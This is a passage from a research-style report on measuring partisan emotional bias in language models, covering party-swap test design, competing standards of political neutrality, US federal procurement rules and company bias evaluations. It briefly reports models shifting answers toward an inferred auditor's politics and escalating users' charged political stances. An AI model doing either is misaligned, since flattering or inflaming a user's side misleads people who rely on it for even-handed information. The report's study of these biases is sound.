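The study is much weaker evidence about the size of that preference. As in the word-labeling test, a forced choice can make a slight preference look extreme. The study also counts a response as biased whenever the model names a party or leader in all three runs, so a "bias rate" of 100% only means that the model never refused. Half the prompts were positive and half negative, so any model that answers all of them will have an exact 50/50 split between positive and negative associations. Several models had this split, and the authors take it as a sign of systematic bias. The authors work for Enkrypt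 AI, a company that sells AI safety tools, so they have a commercial interest in finding problems.

### Models that write as partisans

Some researchers use models to imitate Democrats and Republicans, often as a cheap substitute for a survey. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, tested whether models exaggerate the differences between the parties. They took ten questions from the American National Election Study, most with a scale from 1 to 7, and compared where Democrats and Republicans placed themselves with where six models placed the parties. They summarized the exaggeration with a number, γ:

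predicted Republican mean = actual Republican mean + γ × (actual Republican mean − actual Democratic mean).

If γ is 0, the prediction is accurate. The people in the survey also placed the parties, and their average γ was 0.44. If Republicans average 4.5 on a question and Democrats 3.5, that γ would put Republicans at 4.94. GPT-4's average of 0.89 would put them at 5.39, and the average of 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro would put them at 6.16. All six models exaggerated more than people did, though γ varied a lot from question to question. These are estimates of policy positions, so they don't show that models exaggerate emotions too.

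Models can also err by understating hostility between the parties. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) had models answer a Pew survey as Democrats or Republicans, rating how moral, intelligent, hard-working and open-minded each party's members are. Among real people, the gap between how a party's members rated themselves and how the other party rated them was about 1.6 points. Base models given only a list of demographic facts, including party, produced gaps of 0.05 to 0.69. With long invented life stories, the gaps rose to between 0.70 and 1.32.

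A more elaborate system built on GPT-4o came close to the human gap for Democrats' ratings (1.26, against 1.63 for people), but its effect size was larger (3.63, against 2.21). The effect size is the gap divided by the standard deviation, so the standard deviation was about 0.35 in the model's answers (1.26/3.63) and 0.74 among people (1.63/2.21). The simulated partisans were less hostile on average than real ones, and their answers varied only about half as much.

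*How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025) found a related loss of variety when GPT-4 imitated Reddit users from forums that supported Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump in 2016. GPT-4 wrote almost no comments against the forum's candidate, even though 11.0% of the users in the Clinton forum and 22.3% in the Trump forum had a history of opposing the candidate.

Exaggeration can also appear when nobody asks a model to take a side. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of 1,614 politicians on Wikipedia and on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats. Among politicians with voting records, Grokipedia's biographies of the most liberal ones had also moved further left,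 which a party average would hide. The study measured ideology, not emotion, but the same problem could arise with tone, so a test should include politicians from the middle and the edges of each party.

### A worked design for a party-swap test

The closest measure of an emotional profile is the difference, for each emotion, between how a model writes about Democrats and how it writes about Republicans. None of these studies reports this difference, but a researcher could measure it with paired prompts.

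**Prompts.** Each prompt has two versions, such as "Write a paragraph about the Democratic Party's record on housing" and the same request about the Republican Party. Neither should ask for praise, criticism or emotion. Each request needs several wordings, because Grok's score depended heavily on wording. The prompts should give no hint of the asker's politics. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), a cue that the asker was on the right shifted answers to the right by 0.060 to 0.092 on the study's scale, while "As a progressive Democrat" shifted them left by only 0.003 to 0.017.

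The real parties have different records, and a model may write more angrily about one of them because of something that party did. A second set of prompts should therefore describe invented politicians whose biographies are identical except for their party. If the tone still differs, the party's name is enough to change it.

**Labels.** A classifier marks whether each answer expresses each of the eight emotions toward the party, rather than toward something else in the text. Elbouanani and colleagues found that names change a model's labels, so the researcher should replace party and politician names with neutral placeholders before classifying the answers. Policies mentioned in an answer can still reveal the party, so the researcher should also give the classifier a sample of texts twice, once with each party's name, to see whether its labels change.

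People from both parties should label a few hundred of the same answers without seeing the names. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of the answers that people call angry and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It will shrink every true difference to 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 of its size, so a 5-point difference will look like 3.5 points. Error rates that differ by party are worse because they can create a false difference. If 20% of the answers about each party are angry, but the classifier wrongly flags 10% of the calm answers about Democrats and 15% of those about Republicans, it will label 24% of the answers about Democrats and 28% of those about Republicans as angry.

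A few hundred human labels can't rule this out. With 200 calm answers per party, the difference in false-alarm rates would have a margin of error of about 6 points. The test with swapped names is more sensitive because it compares two versions of the same text.

**The difference and its uncertainty.** For each prompt, the researcher calculates the share of answers about Democrats that express an emotion, minus the share of answers about Republicans. The result for the emotion is the average over all *n* prompts, and its 95% confidence interval is

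average difference ± 1.96 × *s*/√*n*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences across prompts. Suppose 300 prompts produce anger in 17% of answers about Democrats and 22% of answers about Republicans, with *s* equal to 30 points. The difference is −5 points and the interval runs from −8.4 to −1.6. It would be a mistake to treat every answer as independent, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other.

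**Sample size.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs

*n* = 7.84 × *s*²/0.05², with *s*² = τ² + σ²/*k*.

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. *k* is the number of answers per party for each prompt, σ² is the random variation between answers, and τ is how much the true difference varies from prompt to prompt. If anger appears in 20% of answers about one party and 25% about the other, σ² is at most 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.35. A pilot study would have to estimate τ; the table uses 15 points.

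| Answers per party for each prompt | Prompts needed | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,160 | 2,320 |
| 5 | 290 | 2,900 |
| 10 | 180 | 3,600 |
| 20 | 125 | 5,000 |

Repeating each prompt reduces the number of prompts to write, but each extra repeat helps less because repeats don't remove the variation between prompts. Five repeats is a reasonable compromise. The imperfect classifier described above would raise the requirement from 290 prompts to about 560, and a strict correction for testing eight emotions would raise it to about 910, or 9,100 answers. An association network uses far more, with over a million replies.

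### Do associations predict what a model writes?

If associations reliably predicted slant in text, researchers could use them as an early warning. The best evidence that they might comes from studies of race and gender. Bai and colleagues' word-labeling test, for example, predicted practical decisions. Phan and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and others in which models rejected racism when asked directly but made racist decisions about speakers of a dialect. This suggests that indirect tests can reveal bias that direct questions miss, although both studies measured decisions rather than the tone of a text.

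However, Abramski and colleagues acknowledge mismatches between models' internal biases and behavior. The gender stereotypes in their later work were also too unstable to predict much.

A direct test for the parties would compute an emotional profile and measure the tone of written answers for the same models. None of the studies described here does that. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* has a similar structure. It compares how well base models predict the speeches of different European parties with how well the fine-tuned versions translate them. But even a close match between prediction and translation would concern translation quality, not emotion toward a party.

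Indirect evidence gives little support to the idea that a model's emotional associations carry over to its behavior. Llama3's emotional profile is the reverse of the human one, so if it carried over, the model should favor the right. Yet the closely related Llama 3 8B labeled sentences more negatively when they named right-wing politicians, and voted against motions more often when right-wing parties proposed them. It was also among the chatbot models whose language Rozado found to be closer to that of Democrats. Mistral fits the idea better because it associated Republicans with negative emotions, but it also associated them with joy and trust.

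This comparison is rough because the versions of Llama differ slightly, most of the politicians and parties in the other tests were not American, and none of those tests measured separate emotions. Still, using Llama3's emotional profile to predict its political behavior would probably have given the wrong direction.

A test of whether models' emotional profiles correlate with the tone of their writing about the parties would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, or about 14 for a correlation of 0.7. Versions of the same model should not count separately, because they share much of their training. Until someone runs such a test, a lopsided emotional profile is a reason to examine a model's answers about the parties, but researchers shouldn't skip those answers just because the profile is flat.

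## What counts as neutral, and whether a lopsided profile breaches it

Suppose better measurements confirmed that a model has a lopsided profile like the human volunteers', with anger, disgust, fear and sadness closer to Republicans, and joy and trust closer to Democrats. Whether that would make the model partisan depends on the standard of neutrality. Some standards apply to the profile itself, while others apply only to what the model writes.

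### Why full neutrality is out of reach

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define political neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that no AI system can fully achieve it, because a moderate answer is itself a political position and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. They also point to technical obstacles. People with political leanings produce the training data, and because a model picks its words partly at random, it can be neutral on average and still write some slanted answers.

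Even if no answer can be neutral among all possible views, an answer could still be neutral between Democrats and Republicans. Random variation is a reason to judge a model on many answers, which a good test does anyway. Fisher and colleagues still propose eight ways for developers to approximate neutrality, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that it comes in degrees.

| Approximation | What happens | A drawback |
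|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users don't get useful information |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | A fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
| Output transparency | The model labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
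| Uniform neutrality | The model treats similar requests alike, whoever asks and whichever side they concern | Answers can't fit a user's particular needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's leanings | It can reinforce the user's biases |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's known biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among systems with different leanings | Contradictory answers can confuse people |

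A developer can't adopt all eight, because some conflict. For example, under reflective neutrality a chatbot would write angrily about Republicans for a Democrat and about Democrats for a Republican, which uniform neutrality forbids.

### Equal emotion toward both parties

The simplest standard requires a flat profile, meaning no difference between the parties on any of the eight emotions. Our lopsided profile breaches it by definition.

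This standard doesn't require a comparison with people, but it is a poor test of partisanship. A model could fail it without taking a side, for example by linking a party to grief because the party's leader died in a plane crash. A model that associates both parties with equal disgust could meet it. Whether a model meets the standard can also depend on the choice of norm.

### Matching the public's emotions

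A different standard would allow a model to associate emotions with the parties as unequally as the public does. Whether the profile passes would then depend on which people we compare it with. It matches the Small World of Words volunteers perfectly, but not the adults in Pew's 2025 survey, who were about equally angry at both parties. A model held to this standard would also have to change whenever public feeling did.

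*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers who compare models with opinion surveys do not argue that the distribution of human opinion is neutral. If 60% of a country despised one party, a model that matched the public would lean against that party too.

Likeness to people and equal emotion can therefore conflict, and we can calculate by how much. Let *h* be the difference between the parties on some emotion in the human sample, and *m* the same difference in the model, measured on the same scale. Then

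|*m* − *h*| + |*m*| ≥ |*h*|.

The first term is the model's distance from people and the second is its distance from equality. Their sum can't be smaller than the human difference, so a model can meet both standards exactly only if that difference is zero. In the hypothetical sample with 70% Democrats, for example, the difference in fear was 23.8 points, so any model would miss at least one standard by at least 11.9 points.

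Likeness to people is still the right goal for some purposes. A researcher who uses a model to simulate angry voters needs it to sound like them. But a model can simulate voters well without being neutral.

### Equal treatment of paired requests

Uniform neutrality comes closest to the party-swap test. Fisher and colleagues write it as

*M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*),

where *M* is the model, *x* is the request, and *K* and *L* are two sets of circumstances that should make no difference. A question about where to register to vote should get an equally useful answer in a liberal state and a conservative one. A model that expresses a feeling about Trump should express a similar one about Obama.

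A lopsided profile doesn't breach this standard unless it changes the answers. This is a strength of the standard, because users never see the profile. The standard also covers refusals. Fisher and colleagues warn that a system becomes biased as a whole if it refuses political requests from only one side, even if each refusal looks cautious.

However, a model that insults both parties equally would pass this test. The "≈" also leaves the tester to decide how large a difference to tolerate and which requests are really alike. For example, if one party passed a housing law and the other did not, accurate paragraphs on their housing records should differ.

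### Balanced approval from both sides

Drawing on research about conflict mediation, Stray and colleagues argue that neutrality exists so that people on opposing sides can trust the same source. They therefore define a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of as much as possible, and about equally.

For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be the approval scores from the two sides. An answer belongs to the Pareto frontier, *P*(*x*), if no other possible answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval:

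MEA(*x*) = arg min |*s*₁(*x*, *y*) − *s*₂(*x*, *y*)|, over all *y* in *P*(*x*).

MEA stands for maximum equal approval, and "arg min" means the answer *y* that makes the gap smallest. If the frontier is continuous and contains answers that each side approves of more than the other does, it includes exactly one point where approval is equal. If there were two, both sides would approve more of the higher one, so the lower one wouldn't be on the frontier. Stray and colleagues also tried two alternatives, measuring the gap as a ratio and maximizing the lower of the two scores, and got similar results.

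To test the definition, the team chose 20 American controversies about values, such as abortion, gun control and taxing the wealthy. A survey question on each issue sorted participants into two sides. The prompts came from Reddit posts, ten per issue, and ranged from neutral to strongly charged in either direction.

Each prompt got eight answers. GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama each wrote a default answer with minimal instructions. GPT also wrote one answer for each side and one balanced answer. The balanced answer gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence acknowledging tradeoffs and reasonable disagreement. This made 1,600 answers in total (20 × 10 × 8).

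The team recruited 7,434 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person rated how much they agreed with seven statements about each of four AI answers. The resulting data set, called PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings. The main statement was "I approve of this AI response". Scores run from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", with 0.75 for "agree".

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Share of issues where it had maximum equal approval |
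|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

Grok's default answers show why the definition needs the frontier. Their average gap in approval is as small as that of the balanced answers, but both sides liked them less. The average also hides differences between issues, since Grok's answers pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation.

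Both conservatives and liberals approved of balanced answers only slightly less than answers that took their side. Conservatives' approval was 0.68 for balanced answers and 0.74 for answers on their side, and liberals' was 0.69 and 0.75. The drop was much larger on some issues, such as abortion for conservatives (26 points) and shifting police funding for liberals (14 points). Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people's disapproval of including the other side at all.

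The averages are fairly reliable because each row of the table is based on about 3,700 rated answers. The winners on single issues are less certain. If the sides are equal in size, each side gave about 93 ratings per issue for each kind of answer. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error for each side's average is about 0.06, which is larger than many of the gaps. An average of 0.68 is slightly below "agree", so participants approved only mildly.

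Approval was significantly lower when the prompt was charged, especially for the default answers. A test with only calm questions will therefore make chatbots look better than they would with an angry user.

By this standard, too, a lopsided profile is harmless if both sides approve of the answers. PARETO doesn't test whether they would, because its prompts concern policies rather than the parties. Researchers could ask Democrats and Republicans to rate answers about each party. But participants would see one answer at a time, so they could miss a slant that shows only when the two answers are compared. For that reason, approval tests should be used alongside paired prompts.

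### The worry about false balance

A balanced answer can make a weak position look as respectable as a strong one. Some participants in the PARETO study complained of this. After reading a balanced answer on school vouchers, one wrote, "There are not two sides of this coin". Fisher and colleagues list the same risk as a drawback of presenting several views.

Stray and colleagues reply that they chose disputes about values, which facts alone can't settle. For example, they ask whether people favor carbon taxes rather than whether the climate is changing. They also expect participants to punish misleading arguments from the other side, which should push answers toward accuracy, but they leave testing this to future research.

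The reply works for school vouchers. Someone who thinks vouchers are clearly wrong still lives among many people who want them, and a chatbot that hid those people's reasons would leave users less informed. The reply works less well when one side believes something false. Suppose an accurate answer gets an approval score of 0.80 from one side and 0.40 from the other, while a vague answer gets 0.60 and 0.58. Neither answer scores higher with both sides, so both can be on the frontier, and maximum equal approval selects the vague one. People may give low ratings to misleading arguments from their opponents but still approve of mistakes that suit their own side. On factual questions, accuracy should therefore be checked separately from approval.

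Another criticism is that equal treatment preserves the status quo when one side has more power. Stray and colleagues answer that their standard gives a minority's approval as much weight as the majority's, and that people often disagree about which side has more power. This answer seems good enough for the two main American parties, which regularly take power from each other.

### Editorial rules for each prompt and answer

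Journalists have long handled false balance with rules. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals and turned their judgments into a procedure for AI answers about the news. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, describe neutrality as a property of the prompt and the answer together. An evaluator first classifies the prompt and then applies the rules for that type. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, give the fuller account of the rules. Here they are with examples about the parties:

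| Type of prompt | Example | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | "How many Democrats fear the Republican Party?" | An accurate answer |
| Directed | "Write a furious speech against the Republicans." | A furious speech; refusing counts as a failure |
| Loaded | "Why do Republicans hate the poor?" | Correcting the premise without overcorrecting |
| Normative | "Should voters be afraid of the Republicans?" | A balanced answer that doesn't steer the user |

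The rules also forbid false equivalence between claims with strong and weak evidence. A lopsided profile doesn't by itself breach any of the rules, nor does an angry answer to someone who asked for one. But a model would breach them if it added alarm about Republicans to its answer to a plain question about housing.

Two experts who applied the rules independently agreed fairly well, scoring 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wilde and colleagues then had a model judge four models' answers to 3,135 prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave neutral answers to 83.0% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 to 82.2%, GPT-5.5 to 74.8% and Grok 4.3 to 70.1%. Among the failures with a clear direction, left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by 12.7 to 1 for Claude and 15.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5, while right-leaning ones outnumbered left-leaning ones by 4.2 to 1 for Grok.

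Those ratios make the lean look larger than it is because they count only the answers that failed. Claude failed on 17.8% of the prompts, so at most 16.5% of its answers leaned left. At most about 24% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned left, and at most about 24% of Grok's leaned right.

The procedure handles facts and users' requests better than the other standards do, but it requires trusting the experts. Forum AI keeps the full flowcharts secret, so outsiders can't apply them. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have reached different verdicts.

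### What the federal government requires

Executive Order 14319 sets the US government's own standard for the language models its agencies buy. President Trump signed the order on July 23, 2025, and the Federal Register published it as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It does not directly govern the chatbots the public uses.

The order has two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes its call for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). A neutrality rule that names only a cause of the left could itself be called partisan. The White House's Office of Management and Budget left out the DEI example when it restated the neutrality principle.

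*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out that office's guidance for agencies. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. New contracts must require compliance with both principles, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their policies. Agencies may ask vendors for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The guidance expires on December 11, 2027 unless the office decides otherwise.

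Agencies carried this out during 2026. In May, a Department of Energy (2026) purchasing letter described the principles as ones agencies must enforce. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to it, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

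The final clause, which took effect on October 19, is softer. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the GSA dropped the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity. But the government may still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend their use at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that increases bias in a model's answers. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says formal rulemaking will follow.

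The day after the clause took effect, the Pentagon told its purchasing staff that they must comply with the White House's directives and gave them template contract language. So the order and the guidance still apply in late 2026, even though the GSA's clause contains fewer explicit demands.

Critics find the wording vague. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as saying she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that officials could interpret even the softer final clause to suit a political agenda, though he thought it left less room for this than the drafts did.

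A lopsided profile probably does not violate the federal standard. The guidance prohibits intentional encoding, and a model can pick up associations from its training text without anyone intending it. Slanted answers are riskier for a vendor, because the GSA can test for unsolicited ideological content regardless of the developer's intent.

### From a lopsided profile to partisanship

Apart from the demand for equal emotion and the comparison with the public, all these standards require evidence about answers. An argument that a lopsided profile makes a model partisan therefore needs four premises:

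1. The asymmetry is real.
2. It carries into the model's answers.
3. In those answers, it favors a party.
4. Nothing in the facts or the user's request justifies it.

If all four premises are true, the model's answers favor a party without justification. But someone who thinks each premise is 70% likely, given the ones before it, should think there is only a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that all four are true.

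The published profiles depend on the choice of norm and on two ambiguous words, so a skeptic can deny that the asymmetry is real. But researchers can rerun the analysis, and *Beyond Western Politics*, which used a different method based on forced choices, also found that models treat the parties unequally. This makes an asymmetry plausible in general but does not confirm its direction for any particular model. Llama3's profile leans the opposite way from the forced-choice results.

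A real asymmetry in a model's emotional associations may not affect its answers. A reporter who despises a party can write a fair article about it, and fine-tuning may teach a model to do something similar. Associations about race and gender have predicted some of models' decisions, but nobody has shown the same for emotions and parties. If a test finds slanted answers, those answers are enough to show that the model is partisan, though the profile may still help explain why.

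An emotional difference also need not favor either party. "Republicans have every right to be angry about this" associates Republicans with anger but favors them. A researcher can address this objection by recording who feels the emotion and toward whom, then asking supporters of both parties whether the answer favors one of them. If both groups name the same party, there is a strong case that the answer favors that party.

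A difference in how a model writes about the two parties may be justified, but only if the same justification would hold with the parties swapped. If a court convicts one party's leader of bribery, an accurate account will be harsher on that party, and a user who asks for satire wants it to be unfair. But a model that writes harshly about a Republican's bribery should write as harshly about a Democrat's. Researchers can test this by asking it to write about invented politicians who are identical except for their party.

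This reply is limited because the parties also disagree about the facts. Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a model might have to include worse information to treat them equally. Someone still has to check the facts, because comparing tone doesn't show which claims are true.

### Four test cases

Four imaginary models show how the standards differ:

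- **One-sided refusals:** the model has a flat profile, but writes jokes about Republicans and refuses to write them about Democrats.
- **Even answers:** the model has the lopsided profile, but its answers about the parties have the same tone in paired tests.
- **Accurate report:** when a user asks, the model answers that 55% of Democrats were afraid of the Republican Party in 2016, and it is equally ready to report that 49% of Republicans were afraid of the Democratic Party.
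- **Hostile copy:** the model reproduces the emotions of a sample that was 70% Democratic, both in its associations and in its ordinary answers.

| Standard | One-sided refusals | Even answers | Accurate report | Hostile copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal emotion | Met | Breached | Depends on the profile | Breached |
| Matching the public's anger in 2025 | Met | Breached | Depends on the profile | Breached |
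| Paired requests | Breached | Met | Met | Breached |
| Balanced approval | Probably breached | Met if both sides approve | Probably met | Probably breached |
| Editorial rules | Breached | Met if the answers are also accurate | Met | Breached |

The model with one-sided refusals is partisan even though the argument from its profile fails at the first premise. An argument from a lopsided profile can show only one way a model can be partisan. A company would be wrong to publish a flat profile as proof of neutrality, because a rule about which jokes to refuse can favor a party without changing the model's associations.

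If the model answers evenly, the argument's second premise is false. It would be odd to call the model partisan when nobody who uses it receives a slanted answer. The lopsided profile is still a reason to keep testing, because paired tests cover only the requests that someone thought to include, and a new system prompt could make the answers slanted.

A program that counts emotion words would record fear toward Republicans in the accurate report. But the report describes voters' fear, the figure is correct, and the user asked for it. The model would no longer be neutral if it reported only the Democrats' fear when someone asked how supporters of both parties feel, or if it brought up the figure in an answer about housing. Each sentence would still be true, but the choice of what to include would favor Democrats.

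The hostile copy is where likeness to people and neutrality conflict most sharply. It would score perfectly when compared with its own sample, yet all four premises could be true of it: the asymmetry is real, it affects the answers, it favors Democrats, and the only explanation for it is who was in the sample. A researcher's request to imitate those people would justify the same hostile answers, but an ordinary user who asks what the Republican Party has done about housing hasn't asked for an imitation.

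## Testing the chatbot as voters meet it

Most standards of neutrality apply to answers rather than associations, so an auditor needs the answers voters get. Researchers usually collect answers through the API instead, because a program can send it thousands of prompts. These answers can differ from those the app gives, even when the model has the same name.

### What the app adds to the model

The system prompt is the best-known difference. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that around the time xAI changed Grok's system prompt in July 2025, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

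Web search can matter as much. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, reports Washington Post tests of how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an election site that one man built with AI to influence chatbots. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first used nonprofit voter guides, but in the second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief. An auditor who switches search off will miss any slant that comes from such sources, though citing a site doesn't in itself make an answer slanted.

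An app may even pass a question to a different model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when a safety filter flagged a prompt meant for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead in Anthropic's own apps, while the API returned a refusal. Refusals counted through an API may therefore not match what the app's users see, though this example isn't about politics.

Chatbots can also adapt to the person asking. ChatGPT's memory draws on a user's earlier conversations, including details the user never asked it to remember. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University, reports that a model can often access the user's full name, approximate location and usage data even with memory off.

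### The companies' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives, for example on Democratic and Republican health care policies. The tasks include essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures:

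- even-handedness, which means equally deep, engaged and well-supported help for both sides;
- opposing perspectives, which means acknowledging the other side through caveats or counterarguments;
- refusals.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of answers. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. These models are now more than a year old. In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as similar to its earlier models on prompts about bias and integrity.

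The comparison between companies is shaky because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably change a model's even-handedness. GPT-5's even-handedness score of 89% may therefore be a poor estimate of ChatGPT's.

The grading is also less certain than it looks. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs they both graded. But if each grader labeled about 90% of pairs even-handed, they would agree on about 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Their actual agreement therefore closed a bit more than half the gap between chance and perfect agreement. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude put more weight than GPT-5 on whether the two answers had comparable substance and presentation.

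A high score rules out some crude failures, such as three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, but not a difference in emotional tone, which isn't one of the three measures. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 39.3% on Phan and colleagues' contrastive pairs, where the judge looked for 38 rhetorical techniques. The two tests use different models, prompts and definitions of bias, and a percentage from either means little unless the reader knows how bias was defined.

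OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) pays more attention to emotion. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics: one neutral, two mildly slanted and two emotionally charged. One charged question about the border complains of "racist border militarization"; its conservative counterpart begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking graded the answers on five kinds of bias:

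- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political stance, which OpenAI calls user escalation;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more than the other without being asked to;
- refusing without a good reason.

User escalation is the measure most closely related to the emotions this report covers. If a user writes that the country is being invaded, a chatbot would escalate by beginning its answer with "You're right to be furious." It could acknowledge that the user is upset and explain what the law allows without escalating.

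Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as good examples scored above zero. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while charged questions produced a moderate amount, most often as personal opinions, uneven coverage or escalation.

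Charged liberal questions pulled the answers further from objectivity than charged conservative ones did. For neutrality between the parties, this difference matters more than the average score. A chatbot that inflamed only liberals would be helping one party's supporters stay angry, yet its average could be lower than that of a chatbot that inflamed both sides equally. Inflaming both sides equally would still be a problem, though not a partisan one, so an auditor should report escalation separately for each side.

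OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers, including those about recipes and computer code, show signs of political bias. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. The test leaves out web search, so it can't detect the influence of a site such as the Ballot Brief.

### Writing tasks from a real election

People often ask chatbots to write something for them, and the text can be slanted even when no one asked for the model's opinion. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested this before Sweden's September 2026 election. The researchers combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from Swedish online voter guides, with 77 writing tasks adapted from real users' requests, such as speeches, opinion pieces and letters. Each prompt had a neutral, a positive and a negative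 version. Running every combination on six models made 148,302 attempts, of which 146,350 produced usable text.

Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each text by whether it supported or opposed the proposal. When the prompt was neutral, GPT's texts were mostly balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok 4.3's texts were mostly balanced on 9 and mostly gave only supporting arguments on 50. No model's texts mostly opposed any proposal.

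The wording of the prompts probably explains some of that support. One of the paper's examples of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites a case in favor.

Comparisons between models are more informative because every model received the same prompts. Bruinsma and colleagues scored each model's average position on a scale from −2 (opposed) to +2 (in favor).

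| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Health and school staff must report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Sweden should introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Sweden should repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

Grok was more conservative than the others on both proposals about gender. One proposal is liberal and the other conservative, so a general habit of agreeing with proposals can't explain this.

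The results for parties are harder to interpret. All six models were numerically closest to the center-left Social Democrats, though Grok was almost exactly as close to the center-right Moderates. None of the differences between a model's distances from the parties remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) presented this as a sign of moderation.

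The distances can't really show that. The researchers coded each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no zero. A model that wrote a perfectly balanced text every time would score 0 on every proposal, and then

distance from a party = average of |0 − party's position| = average strength of the party's positions.

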